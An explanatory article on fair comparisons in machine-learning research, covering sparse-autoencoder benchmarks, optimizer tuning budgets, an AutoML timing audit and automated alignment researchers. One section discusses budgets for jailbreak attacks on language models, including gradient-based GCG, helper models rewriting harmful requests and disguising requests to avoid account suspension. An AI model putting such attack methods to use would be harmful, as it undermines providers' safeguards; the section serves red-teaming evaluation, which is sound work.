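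They also found a likely reason for Matching Pursuit's low error. With fewer dimensions, the directions of the 16,384 features overlap more. With more overlap, the other designs copied the activations less accurately, but Matching Pursuit copied them more accurately while recovering fewer true features. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

The choice of L0 affected the designs differently. At a higher L0, the SAEs missed fewer true features, but more of their features were active when they should not have been. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reports that F1, a score that combines both kinds of mistake, fell steadily as L0 rose for four of the five designs. For Matryoshka SAEs, it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30, and many of their features were never active at lower values. A comparison at an L0 of 15 would therefore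 have shown Matryoshka SAEs at their weakest and the other four designs at their strongest.

The best L0 was different when the SAE was scored on how closely its directions matched the true ones. That score stayed level or rose slightly as L0 increased. A researcher who wants to steer a model needs accurate directions and might prefer a high L0, while one who wants to detect a concept needs features that are active at the right times and might prefer a lower L0.

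### How small a difference can the benchmarks detect?

Chanin measured how much SAEBench scores vary by chance. He ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with different random seeds. The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
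|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 tasks | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with five features, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading correlation (SCR), 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one probe but not others (TPP), 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score. The 113-task probing test is the most precise in the table. Its tasks come from Kantamneni and colleagues' study comparing SAE probes with ordinary ones.

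SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. In their 500-feature versions, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On the artificial data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

The gaps in the table account only for random variation in scoring, and retraining the same design with a new seed adds more variation. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several tests, including SCR with 10 features and TPP with 100, a different version scored best with each seed. Only 7 of the 34 scores clearly separated the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

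The tests also agreed with each other only when the SAEs were very different. For a set with two designs at L0 values of 50 and 100, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.44. For the similar Matryoshka SAEs it was 0.08, so choosing another test could change which SAE ranked first. These correlations are rough because each set had only four SAEs.

Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure. In the set of very different SAEs, the spread in reconstruction error between SAEs was 14 times as large as the random variation during training. The ratio was 5 to 7 for the probing test with 113 tasks and only 1.8 for the test with descriptions. This may be one reason why researchers still rely on reconstruction error, even though it is a poor guide to feature quality.

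Even the best feature test covers only part of an SAE. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions so that each feature had the wrong one, the score on the 113 probing tasks stayed at 0.881, because a probe uses only the encoder's outputs. Steering with the shuffled SAE would still push the model in the wrong direction.

Chanin is an author of SAEBench and of all three 2026 papers on L0 and benchmarks, and two of those papers use the same artificial data. The audit's tests on real activations during training cover only one language model. Other groups would need to repeat this work on more models before researchers could treat its rankings of designs or tests as settled.

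## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools that receive the same effort?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have so far mostly not beaten simpler tools on the two tasks that researchers have tested most. Ordinary probes usually detect a concept in a model's activations at least as well as probes that use SAE features, and prompting is much better than SAEs at steering a model towards a concept. In two later studies, SAEs came close to some fine-tuning methods, but in both the SAE had advantages that the competing methods lacked.

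### A test on 113 detection tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe predicted the label from the model's activations at the last token.

They used five kinds of ordinary probe: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed copy of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each kind and kept the one with the best validation score. The SAE probes worked as follows:

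1. Run the activations through the SAE to get a score for every feature.
2. Compare each feature's average score on the "yes" texts with its average on the "no" texts.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference.
4. Train a logistic regression on those features alone.

It was reasonable to expect sparse autoencoders to help with probing, because if one feature already represents a concept, a probe should need few examples to find it.

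The main test by Kantamneni and colleagues, which they call the "quiver of arrows", measures whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary probes raises the test score. For each dataset, a researcher picks the probe in the toolkit with the best validation score and applies it to the test data. The team chose this design because someone who builds probes from many SAEs and reports the best test score can easily find an advantage that isn't there.

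With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because validation scores are noisy, so a worse probe sometimes scores highest by chance and replaces a better one.

SAE probes didn't help under harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one label much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. On eight datasets, they also changed the test texts, for example by translating them, and SAE probes often did worse on these texts than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after translation into French because it did not activate on the French phrase.

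### Was it fair to use five baselines against one SAE method?

The SAE side had slightly more chances to win than the baselines, even though it used one kind of probe against five kinds of baseline. It used SAEs of three widths with two numbers of features each, which makes six SAE probes. At ten settings per probe, that is 60 candidates, compared with 50 for the baselines.

An SAE probe came first on 14 of the 113 datasets. If all eleven probes had been equally good and independent, the expected number would have been about 62. That figure is too high because the six SAE probes resemble each other, but counting them as a single method still gives an expected 19. On average, choosing an SAE probe on those 14 datasets did not improve results on the test data.

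Kantamneni and colleagues worked on the layer where the baselines did best, which may have favoured the baselines. But they also chose the SAEs' L0 by average test score across all the datasets, which gave the SAE probes a little information from the test data.

The tests with wrong labels and altered texts provide the strongest evidence that the result does not depend on the number of baselines. Validation data are misleading in these tests, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with one logistic regression, and the SAE probe still lost on average.

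Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more work on SAE probes might reverse their result. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE classifiers beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets after several modifications, but the ordinary probes in that comparison read only a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried one of those modifications, reducing each feature to on or off, and found no significant benefit. They mainly recommend putting as much effort into improving the baselines as into improving the new method.

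### What happened when probes could read the whole text

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their probes used the highest score each feature reached anywhere in the text. The baseline likewise used the highest value each number in the activations reached, so both seemed to have equal access to the text.

This version of the baseline is weak. An SAE feature often has a meaning of its own, so its highest score indicates whether a concept came up. A single number in an activation usually has no such meaning, so its highest value says little. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly and built a better one that learns which tokens matter:

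probe score = sum over tokens t of aₜ × (xₜ · v), where aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned direction q determines how much weight each token gets, the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and the learned direction v is used to detect the concept.

| What the probes could read | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% |
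| All tokens for SAE probes, last token for baselines | 19.6% |
| Either, for both | 8.7% |

In the last row, each side used validation data to choose between its last-token and whole-text probes.

The exact rates are uncertain because the sample was small. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60. That is too few wins to tell whether the rise from 2.2 to 8.7 percent is a real benefit of pooling SAE features.

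Newer SAE designs may also do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The later ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Finding errors that nobody was looking for

SAEs may be more useful when a researcher does not yet know what to look for. One feature that tracked ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences in conflict were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25 percent of them.

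Another feature separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human texts did.

The researchers then showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems. This comparison favours the baseline, because by then they knew what they would find. SAE features also have ready-made descriptions on public websites, which saves researchers some work. On the sentences that were apparently mislabelled in CoLA, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, even though both had learned from the faulty labels.

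### Comparing trained dictionaries with partly random ones

An SAE can also do well on a test without having learned meaningful features, because a few of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. They used the same data, training length and settings as for ordinary SAEs.

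In one version, the decoder's directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder stays random, so the texts that activate each feature are largely a matter of chance. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle).

The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. In the causal editing test, a researcher swaps feature values between cities such as Paris and Tokyo to make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris unchanged.

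| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Features from the soft-frozen SAE were also nearly as easy to describe as those from the trained SAE. A language model given the descriptions correctly predicted the features' activity 88 percent of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90 percent for the trained one.

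The paper's abstract says that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but its headline figures use the best baseline for each test, which is the random decoder for probing and the soft-frozen baseline for editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. Choosing the best of several results favors the baselines here, just as it inflates the results of new methods elsewhere.

The full results favour training more clearly. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing with one feature in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds per SAE, real differences in the remaining comparisons may have gone undetected.

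Some of the close results in causal editing mean little because the test could barely separate a trained SAE from a failed baseline. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE scored 0.527, and the baseline, which explained no variance, scored 0.485.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a minimum similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. It can do that and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to the starting point. That leaves a lot of room to learn, since two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to such a feature, probing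 accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The random encoder gives the cleanest test of probing, since a probe reads only the encoder's output. Its features have random activation patterns, yet probes on them reached an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. It therefore kept about 60 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which makes an accuracy of 0.72 much weaker evidence of what an SAE has learned than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the random versions alongside it.

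### AxBench puts SAEs behind simple ways to steer

Steering tests whether a feature can change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a steering benchmark built from descriptions of SAE features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". It uses 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). A method must make the model incorporate the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

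A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of zero, so a method cannot score well by repeating the concept endlessly.

Editing a model's activations has no effect if the edit is too weak and turns the text into nonsense if it is too strong. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept and method, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

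The table shows average results for some of the methods. Detection scores are AUROCs for recognising the concept in a text. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

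| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Fine-tuning, ReFT-r1, difference-in-means and the linear probe learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while the plain SAE used only the existing description of its feature. Wu and colleagues therefore added an SAE version that used the same examples to choose the feature.

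Giving the SAE the same labels as difference-in-means closed about 90 percent of the gap between them on detection. However, a simple word-counting classifier scored almost the same as the SAE with labels, so the detection task may not need much understanding. The labels did not help at all on steering, because a feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily make the model write about it. The linear probe likewise had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

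The result depends partly on the feature descriptions, which were written by language models and often captured single words instead of broader ideas. If a description is wrong, the SAE loses even if its feature steers perfectly towards something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains at least some of the SAEs' poor performance.

### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly make the model more likely to write certain words, and few do both. Amplifying a feature that responds to the word "primary" had no effect at first, and then the model wrote "school school school". When they amplified a feature that promotes the word "hair", the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl's hair.

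They measure this with an output score, which takes three steps and no labelled data:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it should promote most.
2. Turn the feature up strongly while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,".
3. Take the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens and multiply its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for a token near the top of the model's ranking.

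Arad and colleagues tested SAE steering on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features whose output score exceeded a chosen threshold. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU. The other methods' results come from AxBench.

| Method and source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
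| SAE, new run, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement from feature selection. But the SAE's score had risen before any selection, and this earlier rise accounts for about 30 percent of the total gain at layer 20 and 75 percent at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain it. They drew instructions from three datasets, matching them to the type of concept, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

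At layer 31, the filtered SAE scored 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, but nobody ran ReFT-r1 under the new conditions. Whatever raised the SAE's score might have raised the other methods' scores too. Comparing the SAE with and without filtering is sounder because both scores come from the new run. Filtering improved the SAE's score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

Even that comparison covers different sets of concepts, because the filtered average leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. In Arad and colleagues' wider experiments, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60 percent of features. A developer cannot use the SAE to steer towards the missing concepts. The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method.

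The output score may not be the best way to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the common practice of taking the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best possible steering. Current results may therefore understate what SAEs can do.

### Bringing SAEs close to LoRA

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the feature descriptions with the topic tags that users give posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They dropped features with low output scores and tags with too few posts, and kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs per forum.

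They steered Gemma 2 9B with these pairs at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the SAE's steering score was about the same as the LoRA score from AxBench, but it remained below the score for prompting. They had developed the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fair test of whether the settings carried over. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the available SAEs.

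Their SAE had a larger budget than the methods in AxBench:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths tried per concept | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions used to choose the strength | 5 | 15 |
| Steered responses per concept | 140 | 400 |
| Labels for choosing SAE features | None, or 144 examples | Tags on a whole forum's posts |
| Concepts scored | All 500 per layer | 50 best-matching pairs per forum |

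Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench applied a single strength to all features, and they present choosing one for each feature as an improvement. But the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept and method, so both studies tuned each feature individually. Trying 20 strengths instead of 14 also makes little difference, since under a normal approximation, six more random settings raise the expected best score by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Choosing the strength on 15 instructions instead of 5 probably helped more, because the choice depended less on luck.

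The selection of concepts matters most, because the 50 pairs are the ones where the SAE already had a good feature, whereas LoRA had to learn whatever concepts were on AxBench's list. The new concepts were probably easier too, since prompting scored higher on them. LoRA might also have scored higher on them, but its score came from different concepts at different layers.

Easier concepts don't explain the whole gain. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer, their selected features came close to prompting, while randomly chosen features with their original descriptions stayed well behind it. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions. So there is good evidence that SAEs contain better steering features than AxBench found, but much weaker evidence that these features steer as well as LoRA.

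### What a matched re-test would need

A fair re-test would change the following:

1. **Concepts.** Fix the list before choosing any features and score every method on all of it. If the SAE has no usable feature for a concept, count that as a failure.
2. **Labels.** Give every method the same examples. The SAE can use them to choose a feature, and LoRA can use them for training. Repeat the test with several amounts of data, including none.
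3. **Trials.** Allow the same number of test responses per concept. The SAE can spend them on strengths, LoRA on learning rates and prompting on alternative wordings.
4. **Conditions.** Run every method again with the same model, layers, instructions and judge.
5. **Random dictionary.** Apply the same feature selection to a partly random SAE. Neither rebuttal did this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement needs a trained dictionary and how much comes from searching a large one.

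At 400 responses per concept, SAE steering trials for 1,000 concepts take 400,000 responses before anyone uses the result. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, try to reduce this number by predicting from the dictionary alone which features will be hard to steer. Features with many close neighbours behave differently from isolated ones, and this difference separates easy from hard features with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82, depending on the setting. The prediction is useful for screening, but a developer would still have to test steering strengths on the features that pass.

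In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design that combines several dictionaries with several ways of choosing features and several ways of applying the edit, with equal labels and tuning throughout. A gain that appears with every dictionary would then come from how the features are chosen or how the edit is applied, not from the SAE.

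The survey also describes a comparison that comes closer to this. On CLaS-Bench, which tests how well a method makes Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, researchers applied difference-in-means to both raw activations and SAE features. The method scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. Both edits used the same strength but different layers, and the choice of layers was not the same for both, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

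Giving prompting an equal number of trials could widen its lead. In AxBench, a language model wrote the steering prompt for each concept, without a search over alternative prompts comparable to the search over 14 steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers have already trained the model to follow instructions. That matters for judging how well SAEs capture a model's concepts, but much less for a developer choosing a tool, who benefits from that training whichever method they use.

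## What should count as an equal budget?

No single measure of budget makes every comparison fair. Two methods can have the same number of tuning trials but very different amounts of compute, or the same compute but very different running times. Which method wins can depend on which measure is held equal, so a team has to decide which resource its readers are short of and hold that one equal.

### Five meanings of equal

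| Held equal | Question it answers | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | What happens if I put the new method into an existing recipe? | The method that the recipe already suits |
| Tuning trials | What can I get from a search of this length? | Methods with few settings, or with a well-chosen range for each |
| Training compute | Which method makes better use of each operation? | Methods whose operations run slowly on real hardware |
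| Elapsed time | Which method gives the better result by a deadline? | Methods with fast software, and those that can use many machines at once |
| Cost in use | Which method is better at a price I can pay on every request? | Methods that spend their compute in training |

Equal settings are easy to arrange but hard to defend, because the same number can mean different things in two methods. Li, for example, gave SimPO a β that suited DPO. AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, has a better version of this rule, in which each team chooses one configuration for its own method and must use it on every task. Users can then see what to expect from a method without any tuning, and no method has to run on another's settings.

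Two methods given the same number of trials can still use different amounts of time. Akhtar and colleagues gave the optimizers Muon and AdamW 23 candidate settings each on every task. In their full runs, Muon processed data at 34 to 47 percent of AdamW's speed, so at that rate its 23 trials would take two to three times as long. They also warn that an equal number of trials does not guarantee both searches covered the good settings equally well.

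When trials run in parallel, elapsed time understates the compute used. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports on an AlgoPerf contest with two sets of rules. Under the first, each entry ran five settings per task and was scored on the fastest, so its machines ran for a total of at least five times the scored time. Under the second, each entry had one machine, and any time spent on tuning counted toward its score. The winner under the second set, Schedule-Free AdamW, would have come eighth under the first. Both sets of rules treated all their entrants equally, but the first measured training time with the best of five settings, while the second measured training time including any tuning.

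The compute and time needed to run a model don't differ between two optimizers that train the same network, since the finished models are the same size. They matter a great deal for best-of-16 sampling, which generates sixteen answers to each prompt. The extra compute need not make the user wait much longer, though, because a developer with enough hardware can generate all sixteen answers at once.

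### How much tuning to allow

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tested 100 settings for each of four optimizers on nine tasks, ranging from translation to speech recognition. They divided each task's time limit by the time a run took to reach a target score, then averaged these ratios over the tasks, so a higher number is better. If a run fell short of the target, they projected when it would have reached it.

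| Optimizer | Settings to tune | Median of 100 trials | Best single choice for all tasks | Best choice for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Three teams could give every optimizer an equal number of trials and still recommend three different ones, depending on how they ran the search. DiLoCo had the highest expected score in searches of up to five trials, because almost none of its settings failed badly. NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, was best when one configuration had to serve all nine tasks. Muon was best by a wide margin when the optimizers were tuned separately for each task.

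These rankings depend on the search ranges, which Kasimbeg and colleagues chose so that each contained good values for all nine tasks. A user who doesn't know where the good values lie would need more trials to do as well.

### Muon at equal data and at equal time

AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights together. Muon evens out the strength of the changes in different directions, which takes extra matrix multiplications at every step. In an October 2026 study, Akhtar and colleagues tested whether Muon's better steps are worth the extra time. They trained two small language models and two small image classifiers on a single GPU, with five seeds for each optimizer. The table shows the leading optimizer's advantage in average validation loss over the run.

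| Task | Equal data | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 17.7 million parameters | Muon by 3.3% | AdamW by 7.0% |
| Language model, 33.6 million parameters | Muon by 4.5% | AdamW by 3.4% |
| Images, classes of equal size | Muon by 17.0% | Muon by 19.7% |
| Images, classes of very unequal size | Muon by 22.4% | Muon by 22.3% |

A developer short of training text would choose Muon for all four, while one short of GPU time would choose AdamW for the language models.

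The equal-time result on language is weaker than it looks, because both optimizers followed a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of a full run. When AdamW finished, Muon had completed only 38 percent of its steps on the smaller language model and 47 percent on the larger. By my calculation from the published schedule, Muon's learning rate was still about 76 percent of its peak on the smaller model and 63 percent on the larger, while AdamW's had fallen to 10 percent. Loss usually drops as the learning rate falls, so a Muon run scheduled to end when AdamW did would probably have done better. On the larger model, AdamW's lead in final loss was only 0.7 percent, with a confidence interval that included zero.

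Elapsed time also depends on the software. In this study, the optimizer's own calculations took up 56 to 70 percent of training time with Muon, compared with 6 to 9 percent with AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues used a reference version on one GPU and caution that the time ranking may not hold for larger models or faster code. In a single run on the larger language model, cutting Muon's matrix calculation from five rounds to three saved 22 percent of the time and raised the average loss by 0.7 percent.

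Kasimbeg and colleagues measured the effect of software directly on the AlgoPerf benchmark. They compared a version of Muon in which every GPU repeats the same matrix calculations with one that divides them among the GPUs. Dividing the work raised the score from 0.297 to 0.314 with one team's settings, and from 0.383 to 0.423 with another team's better settings. The settings affected the score more than the software did, but the faster software produced a larger gain with the better settings.

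### One time limit, three amounts of time

A time limit equalises budgets only if something enforces it. In *Winning by Peeking*, from August 2026, two researchers audit their own tool, Orcetra, which automatically searches for a good model of a table of data. They had compared it with two established tools, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1 percent of the datasets.

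Orcetra actually used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It checked the elapsed time before it started training a model but never interrupted training, and its longest run lasted 1,351 seconds. It also chose its best model using the test data, which the other tools used only once.

The researchers corrected both faults, gave each tool the same number of processor cores and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4 to 34.3 percent, compared with 28.0 percent for FLAML and 27.3 percent for AutoGluon. Its remaining leads were not statistically significant.

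Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to unequal compute. They infer this largely by ruling out other causes, and one of their own results fits it badly. In an earlier test with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML had almost equal median times, 30.0 and 31.3 seconds, yet Orcetra won on 78.4 percent of the datasets. Extra time cannot explain most of that lead, and the measured effect of choosing on the test data seems too small to explain it either.

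Even when a time limit is enforced, a method gets less done on a busy machine. When the researchers repeated 131 of the tests under a heavier load, AutoGluon scored worse on 88 of them because it kept roughly to its limit and tried fewer models. Orcetra ran for longer, and its scores were unchanged on 117 of the tests.

### FLOPs or calls for attacks on language models?

In "Risk Under Pressure", Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's budget in FLOPs. A count of operations does not depend on the GPU or the software. It also puts different kinds of work, such as calculating gradients and having a second model rewrite a request, on one scale. They add that energy, time and money can each be calculated from FLOPs with a conversion factor, so a ranking by FLOPs should hold for those too.

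"Fair ASR" (He et al.) favors counting calls to the target model. Every attack on a hosted model needs these calls, and anyone can count them, but outsiders can only guess how many FLOPs a closed model uses. Providers also ration calls and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

The argument from conversion factors works only if the factor is about the same for everything in the comparison. Judging by the figures from Ehghaghi and colleagues, it seems to vary even on one type of GPU. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the FLOPs that the gradient-based GCG attack needed to reach 50 percent risk rose 20-fold, but the GPU hours for a full run varied only about 3.3-fold across all the models. The ratios need not match exactly, because the hours cover whole runs and the FLOPs stop at 50 percent risk, but the difference is large. By both measures, the gradient-based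 attack needs more compute than the other two. FLOPs therefore seem good enough to separate attacks whose compute differs greatly, but less reliable for close rankings or exact ratios.

A FLOP count also depends on what the researchers include. Their formula includes the safety judge in the attacker's compute. The judge is a model of 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens after each attempt. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, one reading takes 32 TFLOPs, while a target of 7 billion parameters needs only 3.5 TFLOPs to write a 250-token answer. The judge therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the compute for a simple template attempt, although a real attacker could read the answer without using a judge. The published totals also do not fit the formula. For seven of the nine models tested with templates, the total compute to reach 50 percent risk is less than the formula gives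 for a single reading.

Calls to the target are easy to observe, but counting only those calls can leave out work done elsewhere. In tests by He and colleagues, with a cap of 100 calls per request, the attack that made the fewest calls to the target needed only 3.9 on average, partly because a helper model rewrote each request, often repeatedly, before anything was sent to the target. He and colleagues therefore record helper calls separately, and found that no attack with a helper model made the fewest calls of both kinds. Counting calls also ignores their length, which may be ten words or ten thousand, and the risk of getting an account suspended, which is higher for an openly harmful request than for a disguised one.

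Each unit suits a different attacker. Someone attacking a hosted model is limited mainly by access, so calls are the natural budget, with the attacker's own compute reported alongside. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can make any number of calls and is limited only by compute, time or money.

### When budgets should differ

Equal attack budgets make sense for comparing two attacks, but a developer testing defences needs the strongest attack the threat model allows. This is because a defence's score against any attack is only an upper bound on its robustness. It is better to keep attacking each defence until further effort stops raising the success rate, even if one defence takes ten times as much work as another.

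Some methods are valuable because they can use a large budget, and a comparison at a small budget would miss this. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which the optimizer Muon did best in short training runs of language models, but two others, SOAP and Kron, overtook it in longer runs. A team can fairly give its new method more compute if it also shows how the baseline performs with the same amount.

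Old baselines pose the opposite problem, because years of unrecorded tuning have gone into their default settings. Of the 100 NAdamW settings in the AlgoPerf search, 70 scored 0.20 or less, and the best scored 0.99. A team that starts from a well-known default may benefit from such a search but report only one trial.

A mistake in the same contest shows how strong a well-tuned old method can be. The second-place entry was submitted as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past updates to AdamW. The entry was set to phase in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were meant to take only 8,000 to 113,000. The average had almost no effect, so the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that actually used the slow average came twelfth of thirteen.

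Settings inherited from earlier work help less on unfamiliar tasks. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for two speech-recognition networks barely overlapped, even though both were trained on the same recordings. A team can't give a new method ten years of past use, but it can search for settings afresh for both methods, over ranges chosen with equal care, and also run the baseline at its best-known settings.

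Human effort is even harder to equalise. Someone who has used a method for years gets more done in an hour than a newcomer, and hardly any papers record people's hours or experience. AlgoPerf's timing, for example, excludes the time that programmers spent making Muon faster.

### Automated researchers against human ones

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, did record the human effort. It compared training methods devised by AI agents with methods proposed by 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each method was meant to reduce one specific fault in a small language model, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. Results were combined over several benchmarks,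 and a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. People proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The two sides had very different budgets for each fault:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five agents for up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Methods scored | 44 to 221 | 1 to 7 |
| Feedback | A score after every method, plus the other agents' results and code | None |
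| Chance to revise | After every score | None |
| Price of labour | About $4 per agent per hour | $150 per hour |

The agents had an advantage in trials and feedback, but not in money. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, while one idea from a human could cost $1,200. These figures exclude GPU time, and the agents used far more of it.

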